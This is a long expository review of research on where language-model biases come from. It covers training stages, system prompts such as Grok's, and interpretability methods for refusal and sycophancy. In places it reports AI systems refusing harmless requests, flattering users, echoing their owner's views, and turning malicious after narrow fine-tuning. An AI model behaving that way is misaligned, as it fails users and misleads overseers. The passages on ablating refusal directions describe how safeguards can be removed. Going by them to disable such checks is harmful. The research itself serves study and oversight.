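Most companies publish no more than a base model and a finished one. OLMo 3 is more informative because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also released the training data and the versions in between. After pre-training, the model learns from example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then directly from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check.

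Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed its habits through these stages. They used 4,442 requests for arbitrary choices, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". The model answered each one 30 times as written and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, for example choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. If D is the share of direct answers that name the favourite and F is the share of scenario answers that name it too, the depth of the bias is

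π = D × F.

A bias counts as deep if D is above 0.65 and π is above 0.40, and as shallow if only D passes its threshold. The base model had deep biases on 9.8 per cent of requests and shallow ones on 8.0 per cent. By the final stage, deep biases rose only to 12.6 per cent, while shallow ones reached 38.9 per cent. Post-training therefore mostly added shallow biases, which depend on the wording and which a researcher testing with a single prompt is likely to mistake for opinions.

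However, the later versions did not inherit all their deep biases from the base model. Among the deepest in the SFT version, 62.3 per cent had the same favourite answer as the base model, so post-training had changed the answer in more than a third of cases. Further training removed about two-fifths of both the deep and the shallow biases. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, because this training cut them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were far fewer deep biases to begin with.

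When training data is open, researchers can sometimes find the example that taught a model a habit. OLMo's base model always answered "1" when asked for a random number, while the SFT version usually answered "42". In one of the SFT examples, an assistant offers 42 in reply to such a request. Matches like this were rare, and Vo and colleagues think that most biases come from patterns spread over many examples. Even with full access to the training data, a critic usually won't find a single document that made a chatbot partisan.

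Comparing two versions of post-training can narrow down the cause further. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1's chat version acquired a bias toward harmless options at the DPO stage. A related version trained for step-by-step reasoning also went through DPO but did not acquire the bias. The chat version's DPO data ranked an assistant's behaviour, while the reasoning version's data ranked the quality of reasoning. The bias therefore probably came from the content of the DPO data rather than the method itself.

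For political opinions, the result for OLMo differs from the one for Qwen. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's base version already took the same side as the later versions on the policy issues they tested, but less firmly. Political text made up a smaller share of the instruction data than of the pre-training data, but it was more one-sided. The correlation between the stances in the data and the model's stances rose only from 0.91 for the base version to 0.96 for the SFT version. With eight issues, the margins of error are far too wide to show that the match improved. The data also leaned the same way at every stage, so we can't tell from the correlations how much each stage contributed.

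In 2023, Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pre-training of small language models on partisan news and Reddit posts, and the models' Political Compass scores moved with the slant of the text. Training on film reviews or mathematics problems can move those scores too, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it seemed that political bias comes from pre-training data, although people often cite it as proof.

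Comparing a model's answers across languages can also help identify the source of a bias. In Lim and Röttger's study, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of wholly favourable answers on China-related issues from 10.9 to 30.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6.0 to 22.1 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has no obvious reason to want this increase, so the part that the two models share is more likely to come from Chinese-language training text than from loyalty to the Chinese government. Bladon and Bent's results also support this explanation, because switching to Chinese moved their post-trained models toward China only slightly more, on average, than it moved the base models, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.66).

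Post-training can also remove a slant from a model's answers while leaving what could produce it inside the model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy, and a sentence about abortion with an argument for access. The post-trained version gave a balanced summary each time. Tam also measured both versions' activations along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text in the post-trained model. The scores spanned about 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the post-trained one. Tam notes that the base model's scores are not a reliable measure of partisanship, because the direction came from the post-trained version. The continuations are clearer evidence. They show that the base model slanted individual sentences in both directions,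 so an average would have hidden the slants.

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Ceron and colleagues asked about policies such as welfare and migration. The web is full of arguments about these, and a base model can learn a stance by imitating them. Bladon and Bent asked about imaginary incidents between countries such as Canada and Indonesia, where there is much less to imitate. Itzhak and colleagues measured reasoning errors and fine-tuned their models only on examples, without ratings. A model could easily get its view of taxes from pre-training and its view of China from post-training.

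Nor is there any doubt that post-training is able to create a political lean. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward out of separately scored behaviours,

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

where each s is a score for one behaviour and each w is its weight. They raised the weight on arguing for conservative positions, lowered the weight on arguing for liberal ones by the same amount, and trained three open models on the answers that scored highest. All three moved to the right, including on topics that the training had left out. The researchers held everything else fixed, so the weights caused the change. Finding out whether something similar happened to Qwen would require an experiment like Itzhak and colleagues', with Alibaba's post-training applied to another company's base model. Alibaba has not disclosed enough for outsiders to do this.

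### Causes outside the weights

A bias in a finished product may not come from the model. The simplest way to check is to send the same requests through every available route to the model.

| Route | What can shape the answer | What a difference from the row below suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Public app or website | Weights, the company's system prompt, filters, search results, stored facts about the user | The product's instructions, tools or filters |
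| Programming interface (API) | Weights, the investigator's own system prompt, the provider's filters | A filter on the provider's servers, or a hidden instruction |
| Open weights on one's own computer | Weights and the investigator's own system prompt | – |

The comparison is fair only if all the routes run the same version of the model with the same settings, and companies often don't say whether they do.

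*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, illustrates the second row. When the researchers sent sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max over the internet, they received HTTP 400 errors instead of answers. They infer that a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. That is plausible, but HTTP 400 can mean any kind of faulty request. Sending harmless prompts of the same length and format would show whether the subject caused the errors.

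Other restrictions are in the weights. The same study cites evidence that DeepSeek R1's refusals persist in smaller models that were trained on its output and run without DeepSeek's servers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies building products on DeepSeek's open weights can unknowingly pass on such restrictions, so a product may censor answers without its maker intending it.

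System prompts caused two of the best-known failures of 2025, both involving Grok. On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts from then on. On 8 July, the same account praised Hitler. xAI blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and one to match the tone of the post. It said it had identified the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and running the system again (ablation). It also said that the underlying language model was not the cause.

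This is the right kind of test, though only xAI could run it. Outsiders could see from the published prompts that xAI had recently added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and had deleted it after the posts. xAI's explanation named other lines, although it was natural to blame that one. A published prompt is a good source of hypotheses, but testing them requires removing the suspect line and seeing whether the answers change.

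A third case, also from July 2025, had no such line. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a contested question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found nothing in the system prompt that told it to consult Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok did not look up Musk's views. xAI later said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was built by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of either. If xAI's account is right, nobody had told Grok to follow Musk's politics, even though it behaved as if someone had.

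### From a cause to an intention

Knowing which stage of training produced a pattern doesn't show whether the developer intended it. Bladon and Bent blame "the humans" in their title, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a preference for a country was deliberate or a side effect of training for helpfulness or caution. Such side effects do occur. Gaebler and colleagues fitted their reward to rankings of answers and discovered that it rewarded sycophancy, which they had not intended. They noticed this only because their reward consisted of separate weights that a person could read.

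Some research includes intention in its definitions. *R1dacted* (2025) defines "local censorship" as a refusal that DeepSeek R1 gives and comparable models don't, and adds that such refusals reflect the owner's "specific policies or intentions". Researchers can observe that R1 refuses where other models don't, but this comparison can't confirm that the owner's policies or intentions are the reason. An accident in R1's training data might also make it refuse a question that other models answer.

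Google's Gemini shows that inferring a single intention from a model's behaviour can mislead. In February 2024, Gemini produced images of Black Vikings and of Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Many critics saw one political programme behind both behaviours. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for a time, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, named two faults in a published explanation. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where a range made no sense. Separately, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests.

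On this account, the critics were partly right, in that Google intended Gemini to show a range of people, though not when asked for Vikings. The refusals had a different cause, so correcting the images would not have stopped them. But Raghavan had an interest in describing the failures as accidents, and outsiders could not inspect the tuning to check his account. Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, using a newer image model and starting with paying subscribers.

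In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because several chatbots, when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, had put Donald Trump last. Bailey treated this as a sign that the companies were distorting the facts. Any ranking on this disputed matter had to put some president last. As with the two poems, several causes could have produced such answers, and Bailey gave no reason in his letters to prefer company policy as the explanation. But he also demanded internal documents about how the companies shape their chatbots' answers, which could have settled the question.

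Documents are better evidence of intent than slanted answers because they are much more likely to exist if the slant was deliberate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company deliberately taught its model a slant. If a slanted answer is 80 per cent likely when the slant is deliberate and 70 per cent likely when it is accidental, then by Bayes' rule seeing one raises the chance only to 33 per cent. Then she finds a training guideline that asks for the slant. If 60 per cent of companies with that aim would write it down, and 2 per cent of companies without it would have a document that looks like such a guideline, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. Finding no document would lower it to about 17 per cent, which is a smaller change because people don't record everything they intend.

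A document may also reveal its author's intent without revealing the developer's. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Someone almost certainly meant to protect the two men. xAI removed the line, and a co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval. The prompt could not show whether this was true, so judging the company's intent would have required records of who approved the change.

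The July 2025 "woke AI" order, which limits American federal purchases to neutral models, depends on the same distinction. It says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under this wording, a left-leaning answer is not a violation if the lean came from the web and nobody intended it. The order cites Gemini's historical images as an example of the problem and blames the priority that the model's training gave to diversity, equity and inclusion, but Google's explanation only partly supports this.

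The order lets companies comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and says that agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to request documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Such documents are a sensible way to judge a company's intentions, but a company whose documents show no bias can still sell a model with a strong accidental bias, which only tests of the model's answers would detect.

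China's rules leave less to infer about a developer's intent. The interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer, which must include questions about China's political system, history and culture. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

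These documents show that the state intends some of the refusals that researchers have measured, which the refusals alone could not show. But the documents don't explain every refusal. The Chinese-developed models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused many individuals' requests for opinion pieces supporting government policy, even though the measures give a company no obvious reason to refuse such requests and the standard discourages needless refusals. A company might still accept needless refusals because it fears a single forbidden answer more than many unhelpful ones. To find out, an investigator would need the instructions that the company gave its raters, or two versions of the model, one trained with those instructions and one without.

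## Looking inside the model for separate mechanisms

Even a developer who knows every training example may not know whether two similar answers come from the same process inside the model. Suppose a chatbot won't describe an obscure senator's record and won't write a satire of a famous one. It may apologise in the same words both times, although it lacks information in the first case and is being cautious in the second. If the two refusals depend on separate mechanisms, a single motive is less likely to explain both. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for such mechanisms.

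### How researchers find and test a direction

A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. To find a direction for some behaviour, such as flattery, researchers run the model on examples with flattery and examples without it, and average the activations in each set. The direction is the difference:

d = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it.

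This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If the flattering examples were also longer, d would partly represent length.

Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even a cosine of 0.4 means that two directions are related.

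A direction that separates two sets of examples may play no part in the behaviour, because a model can represent that a text is flattering without using that information. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations. If the model then flatters users more often, the direction is enough to produce flattery, at least under those conditions. Ablation removes the component of the activations along the direction. If the flattery stops, the model may have depended on that direction, or the ablation may have damaged the model more generally. Researchers therefore check whether other abilities survive and whether changing a random direction has the same effect. Very strong steering is also hard to interpret, because it can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

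### What different kinds of refusal have in common

In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues argued that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse harmful ones less often. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that the earlier work treated all safety violations as one class and did not look beyond safety. It therefore does not establish that a chatbot's refusals to discuss a massacre and to discuss explosives have the same cause.

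Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven categories covered safety or policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other four covered requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, required an ability the model lacked, or treated the model as a person.

In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes nearly coincided (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and general safety were close to perpendicular (0.13). Sampling error can't explain such differences, because separate samples from one category gave directions with cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99. However, most categories shared the same pool of harmless comparison prompts, which may have made their directions look more alike than they are.

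Steering along these different directions had much the same effect. At full strength, every one of them made Gemma refuse more than 90 per cent of the harmful prompts and of the harmless ones. The other two models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen refusing about half the prompts of each kind, as it had without steering. Joad and colleagues compare the shared effect to a single control knob.

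When a model refuses nearly everything, the effects of different directions can't differ much, so weaker steering is a better test. At an intermediate strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 per cent of harmless prompts, and the seven safety directions made it refuse 56 to 82 per cent. Some of the similarity at full strength is therefore a ceiling effect.

The choice of direction also changed the wording of the refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that an AI assistant is "not capable of stealing money from an old lady" if it was steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. Steered along the direction for inappropriate topics, it called the theft "morally reprehensible and illegal". In a sample of 25 prompts, all of Gemma's refusals under the first direction cited inability. Llama's refusals under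 the same direction most often cited safety, so the effect on wording is less general than the effect on refusal itself. Still, the effect on wording suggests that the reason given in a refusal can vary while the decision to refuse stays the same. The four reasons ChatGPT gave in 2023 for not praising Trump may therefore have had one cause or several.

Joad and colleagues also ablated a direction derived from safety prompts and report that 30 to 50 per cent of refusals typically remained in the non-safety categories. The clearest comparison is in Gemma, which refused all the relevant test prompts before the ablation. Afterwards it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of prompts in the four non-safety categories, but at most 15 per cent in the safety categories. The safety direction evidently contributed to both kinds of refusal, but something else sustained many of the non-safety refusals.

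The other two models fit this pattern less well. After ablation, Llama refused only 11 per cent of incomplete requests and Qwen 15 per cent. Llama still refused 43 per cent of requests in one safety category. The researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's refusals, so it is unclear how many Llama and Qwen would have refused before ablation.

### Why one control does not imply one cause

A small geometrical example shows how two unrelated causes can respond to the same control. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activations lie far enough along a direction w. Cause A, say a gap in the training text, shifts the activations along a. Cause B, say a learned rule about elections, shifts them along b:

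a = 0.6w + 0.8u and b = 0.6w + 0.8v,

where w, u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between a and b is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the two directions are quite different. Yet steering along either one raises refusals equally, because both contain the same amount of w. The parts along u and v might affect only the wording.

Ablating a removes everything that cause A contributes. It turns b into b − 0.36a, whose part along w is

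0.6 − 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.384.

Nearly two-thirds of B's push toward refusal remains, which may be enough to still produce some of B's refusals. This is roughly what Joad and colleagues observed. Ablating w itself would stop both kinds of refusal, but it would show only that both causes act through w. An investigator who finds one direction that controls a chatbot's refusals about elections, weapons and its own developer still can't conclude that those refusals share a cause, let alone a motive such as self-protection.

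Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun that separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. The second direction corresponds to w, since many different judgements could lead to it. Joad and colleagues also cite evidence from Kissane and colleagues that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests, so post-training may strengthen an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

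To find out what the directions consist of, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. For each category, they ranked the 16,384 features of a layer in Gemma by how much more often each was active before refusals than before ordinary answers. Nearly 900 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The other top-ranked features made the top 1,000 for only some categories and matched particular subjects or styles of refusal, such as legal disclaimers.

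This suggests a shared core with specialised features around it, but the size of the core is uncertain because a list of 1,000 features may include many that hardly distinguish refusals from answers. The features are also hard to label. Given a mixture of prompts, GPT-4 described one feature as being about harmful public messages, but given prompts about the model's abilities, it described the same feature as being about unsupported media.

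Another piece of evidence for the core is weaker than it first appears. According to the main results, ablating a direction drawn evenly from all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. In the appendix, those figures belong to other selections of prompts, and evenly drawn prompts average between 27 and 46 per cent. The categories do overlap, but a single direction captures less of that overlap than the main results imply. Joad and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

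### Missing knowledge and safety

The prompts in the 11 categories differed in topic and style as well as in the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the differences in topic and style by using 213 sets of four matched prompts. For example, one prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another for the number of a real private individual, which it should not give out. The other two would be near copies without these obstacles, so the model should answer them.

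Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its refused counterpart to get one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. They used Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with versions of all three that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

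They also split each direction into a part along the average of the two, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a perpendicular remainder, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures make the common part look dominant, but they add nothing to the cosine, c, because

common part = √((1 + c)/2) and remainder = √((1 − c)/2).

Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part of 0.71, so the cosine is easier to interpret. By that measure, the directions overlap a great deal but still lie 37 to 46 degrees apart.

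The overlap was also lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell refused safety prompts from their answerable copies. It was right 80 to 86 per cent of the time on knowledge prompts, about as often as on safety prompts. A probe trained on knowledge prompts was right about 95 per cent of the time on knowledge prompts but only 58 to 63 per cent of the time on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

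Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism, while knowledge refusals depend more on a separate assessment of whether the model can answer. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe learned to detect unfamiliar names, since many of the refused knowledge prompts mention invented people or things and their answerable copies do not. Such a probe would work very well on knowledge prompts and badly on safety prompts.

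In the last few layers, the two kinds of refusal became easier to distinguish. The common direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. But to refuse at all, the model must already have detected that a name is fictional or a request is sensitive, so the late layers may mainly affect how it explains the refusal.

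Steering partly supported this account. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse harmless prompts more often, with a strong effect in the retrained Llama and only a small one in the retrained Gemma. In an example from the paper, the parts specific to each direction changed whether the refusal cited uncertainty or safety.

The prompts are clear cases, because the researchers kept only those that all six models refused or answered, as intended. Refusals on contested questions are often less clear. A model that knows little about a protest in a country with strict censorship may refuse to discuss it for both reasons.

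### Refusal as a lack of ability

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) argues that a model may refuse a harmless political request because it lacks the internal representations needed to reason from the requested viewpoint. If so, some refusals that look like partisanship or caution are closer to failures of understanding.

Kabir gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B 126 political questions with two possible answers. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, with liberal arguments, conservative arguments or none. Gemma took on both roles readily. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on divisive social issues. Steering toward conservative answers made Gemma give more of them but mostly made Llama refuse more.

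Kabir then used sparse autoencoders and found that, on average, 7.3 times as many features were active per question in Gemma as in Llama. Gemma had hardly ever refused, but it began refusing often on most topics when Kabir ablated 71 of its most relevant political features. Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it has too few political features.

The feature count is weak evidence for this. It includes every feature active on a question, even those unrelated to politics. After Kabir selected features that responded differently to the two sides' answers, 71 remained in Gemma and 16 in Llama. Even this comparison depends on the two sparse autoencoders, which came from different projects. Kabir notes that they had the same number of features and similar training text, but sparse autoencoders of the same size can differ in how many features they allow to be active at once.

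The ablation is a better test, but the main results lack a control that removes 71 other active features from Gemma. Kabir concedes that the ablation may have reduced the model's general ability, since it sometimes failed to follow instructions. If damaged models tend to refuse, removing almost any important features could cause refusals. Even a convincing result in Gemma would show only that missing features can cause refusals, not that they cause Llama's.

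Two facts count against this explanation for Llama. Each question had only two answers, so a model that could identify the liberal one could find the conservative one by elimination. And in Tam's experiment, the base version of the same Llama model continued "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy. One sentence is not a sustained argument, but it suggests the model had some of the necessary material before post-training. Post-training that discouraged conservative role-play would explain the refusals at least as well as a lack of ability would.

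A more direct test would be to ask Llama to use the same knowledge without adopting the role, for instance by summarising the conservative case on an issue or judging which of two arguments a conservative would find more persuasive. If Llama did this well but still refused the role, lack of ability could not be the main reason for the refusal. If it did badly, Kabir's explanation would become more plausible. Inability may also be more common with political traditions that are rare in English-language training text than with American conservatism.

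### Separating kinds of agreement with the user

A chatbot that agrees with users who hold opposite views on taxes, and praises every user's poetry, seems to want to please. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether such behaviours depend on one mechanism. Their main experiments used simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no view. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who says it is 6 counts as genuine agreement. Either answer can also include praise, such as telling the user that they are brilliant.

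In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), although they came somewhat closer together in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change in the behaviour they were steering, in percentage points, with the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

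| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Depending on the model and behaviour, steering had a noticeable and selective effect in only 11 to 63 per cent of layers. It was less selective on questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. On these questions, the direction for sycophantic agreement affected its target about 4.5 times as much as it affected the other behaviours. For genuine agreement, the figure was about 2.9 times. In conversations where the user kept pressing a false assumption, steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3 30B give in about a quarter of a turn earlier on average, while steering toward genuine agreement had almost no effect.

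The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the user is right, so part of the separation between them may come from the model's representation of what is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. Praise is easier to distinguish because it occurred with both true and false claims. Its separate direction counts against a single mechanism inside the model producing both praise and false agreement. The two could still have a common cause in training if raters rewarded both agreement and praise.

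Earlier researchers successfully steered "sycophancy" as if it were a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each of them, so steering with it can shift them all.

### When steering changes more than its target

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a mixed direction. Llama 3 8B responded to users who took either side of 25 topics, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the Earth is flat. Even without steering, the model had a fairly stable preference for books over films, which could look like sycophancy if only one side were tested. It agreed 90 per cent of the time with a user who preferred books, but usually disagreed with a user who preferred films.

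Buchan took the difference between a model's activations before it disagreed and before it agreed, and used that direction to steer the model toward disagreeing. Steering made the model less sycophantic, but also less willing to affirm established facts, such as that the Earth is round. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89 per cent from a starting rate of 93 per cent. On established facts with a similar starting rate, agreement with the true statement fell by 14 per cent.

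This direction seems to have lowered the general tendency to agree, which is t in the earlier equations for reversed statements. A test that used only false factual claims would have missed this side effect, because the model already hardly ever agreed with them.

Buchan could predict how much steering would affect each topic from the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which measured how readily it agreed with either side. This measure correlated strongly with the effect of steering (r = 0.88), and the correlation held on 12 new topics (r = 0.84). Calculating it doesn't require access to the model's weights. It isn't a perfect measure of sycophancy, though. The model agreed with both sides about the ethics of zoos, but steering changed its answers much less than the measure predicted.

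Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of the model's activation space. The similarity between the regions was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. Yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both regions. Researchers may therefore be able to detect a distinction in a model's activations without being able to use it to control the model.

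This result seems to conflict with the selective steering that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported, but the two studies built their directions differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, whereas Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement. Buchan also steered at an early layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement hardest to tell apart in the early layers, at least in Qwen.

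### Trying to read a motive from activations

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for something closer to motives. They proposed that a model might agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with system prompts describing these three personalities and with a neutral one. GPT-4o-mini, given only the answers, identified the condition 57.8 per cent of the time in a five-way choice. A probe on the activations was always right from layer 14 onward.

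The probe may have achieved its perfect score by detecting the different system prompts, since a model's activations contain information about the instructions it has just read. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personalities, using situations meant to bring out each mode. The probe was still right 96.7 per cent of the time, but the situations differed too, so it may have detected flattery in the user's message or the threat of a quarrel. Jain and colleagues accept that the separation may reflect regularities in the text rather than motivational states.

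The paper's tests of mechanism give more support to a shared process than its abstract suggests. In the detailed results, the three modes used largely the same attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between pieces of text, although the abstract states that the modes rely on distinct attention circuitry. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. All three modes also shared a dominant direction. Adding the mode-specific directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the approval-seeking and warm behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic run changed little.

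Jain and colleagues also found that Gemma's activations under the neutral prompt were closest to the conflict-avoiding mode in 85 per cent of cases. They infer that training has made the model more inclined to avoid conflict than to seek approval. But the neutral activations had to be closest to one of the three modes, and the conflict-avoiding prompt may have changed the activations least. To test the motive, researchers would need situations in which avoiding conflict and winning approval call for different answers, such as a user who admires people who argue back.

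### Predicting what the model would do

A finding about a model's internals helps identify a motive only if it predicts how the answers would change in other circumstances. A probe may separate two sets of examples perfectly, as Jain and colleagues' did, without predicting those changes. In the August 2026 evaluation of CHIVE, the method that automates counterfactual investigation, three tools for reading activations predicted counterfactual outcomes no better than reading the transcript did.

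The result concerns only those three tools, and others may extract more from the same activations. For now, an explanation based on activations needs the same check as one based on behaviour. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a protest and its activations suggest missing knowledge, an investigator can supply a reliable account of it and ask again. If the chatbot still refuses, missing knowledge was not the only cause.

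## Testing whether one disposition lies behind many answers

If a chatbot refuses to criticise a government, praises its economic record and deflects questions about its prisons, a single disposition to protect the government may lie behind all three patterns. An investigator can test this by looking for results that they wouldn't expect if the patterns had separate causes. The patterns should vary together, so a version of the model that praises the economy more should also deflect more questions about prisons. The slant should also appear on topics that nobody has trained or tested the model on. Anything that weakens the disposition should weaken all three patterns together.

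Researchers have seen all of this happen in language models, though mostly in models that they had trained to misbehave.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, with incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The spread from car advice to money advice suggests that at least some of the bad answers share a cause.

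The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled the malicious answers. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions less so. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones.

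Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. Further training on good examples also had broad effects. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers of a model that had learned to write insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, although health had nothing to do with the original fault.

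Later work supports the idea that the characters come from pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models with single features and made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the activation space before any misaligned model exists, so its account isn't fitted after the fact.

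Another possibility is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes to test this by adding a second training goal that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in each character's voice. If the assistant still became harmful, the damage could not be necessary for the broad misbehaviour. If it did not, the misbehaviour might have a common cause in a general breakdown, which would hardly count as a disposition.

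### One character or several

Wang and colleagues also found differences that are easier to explain by a family of related characters than by a single disposition. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice produced more absurd or satirical answers than training on subtly wrong advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the trained models.

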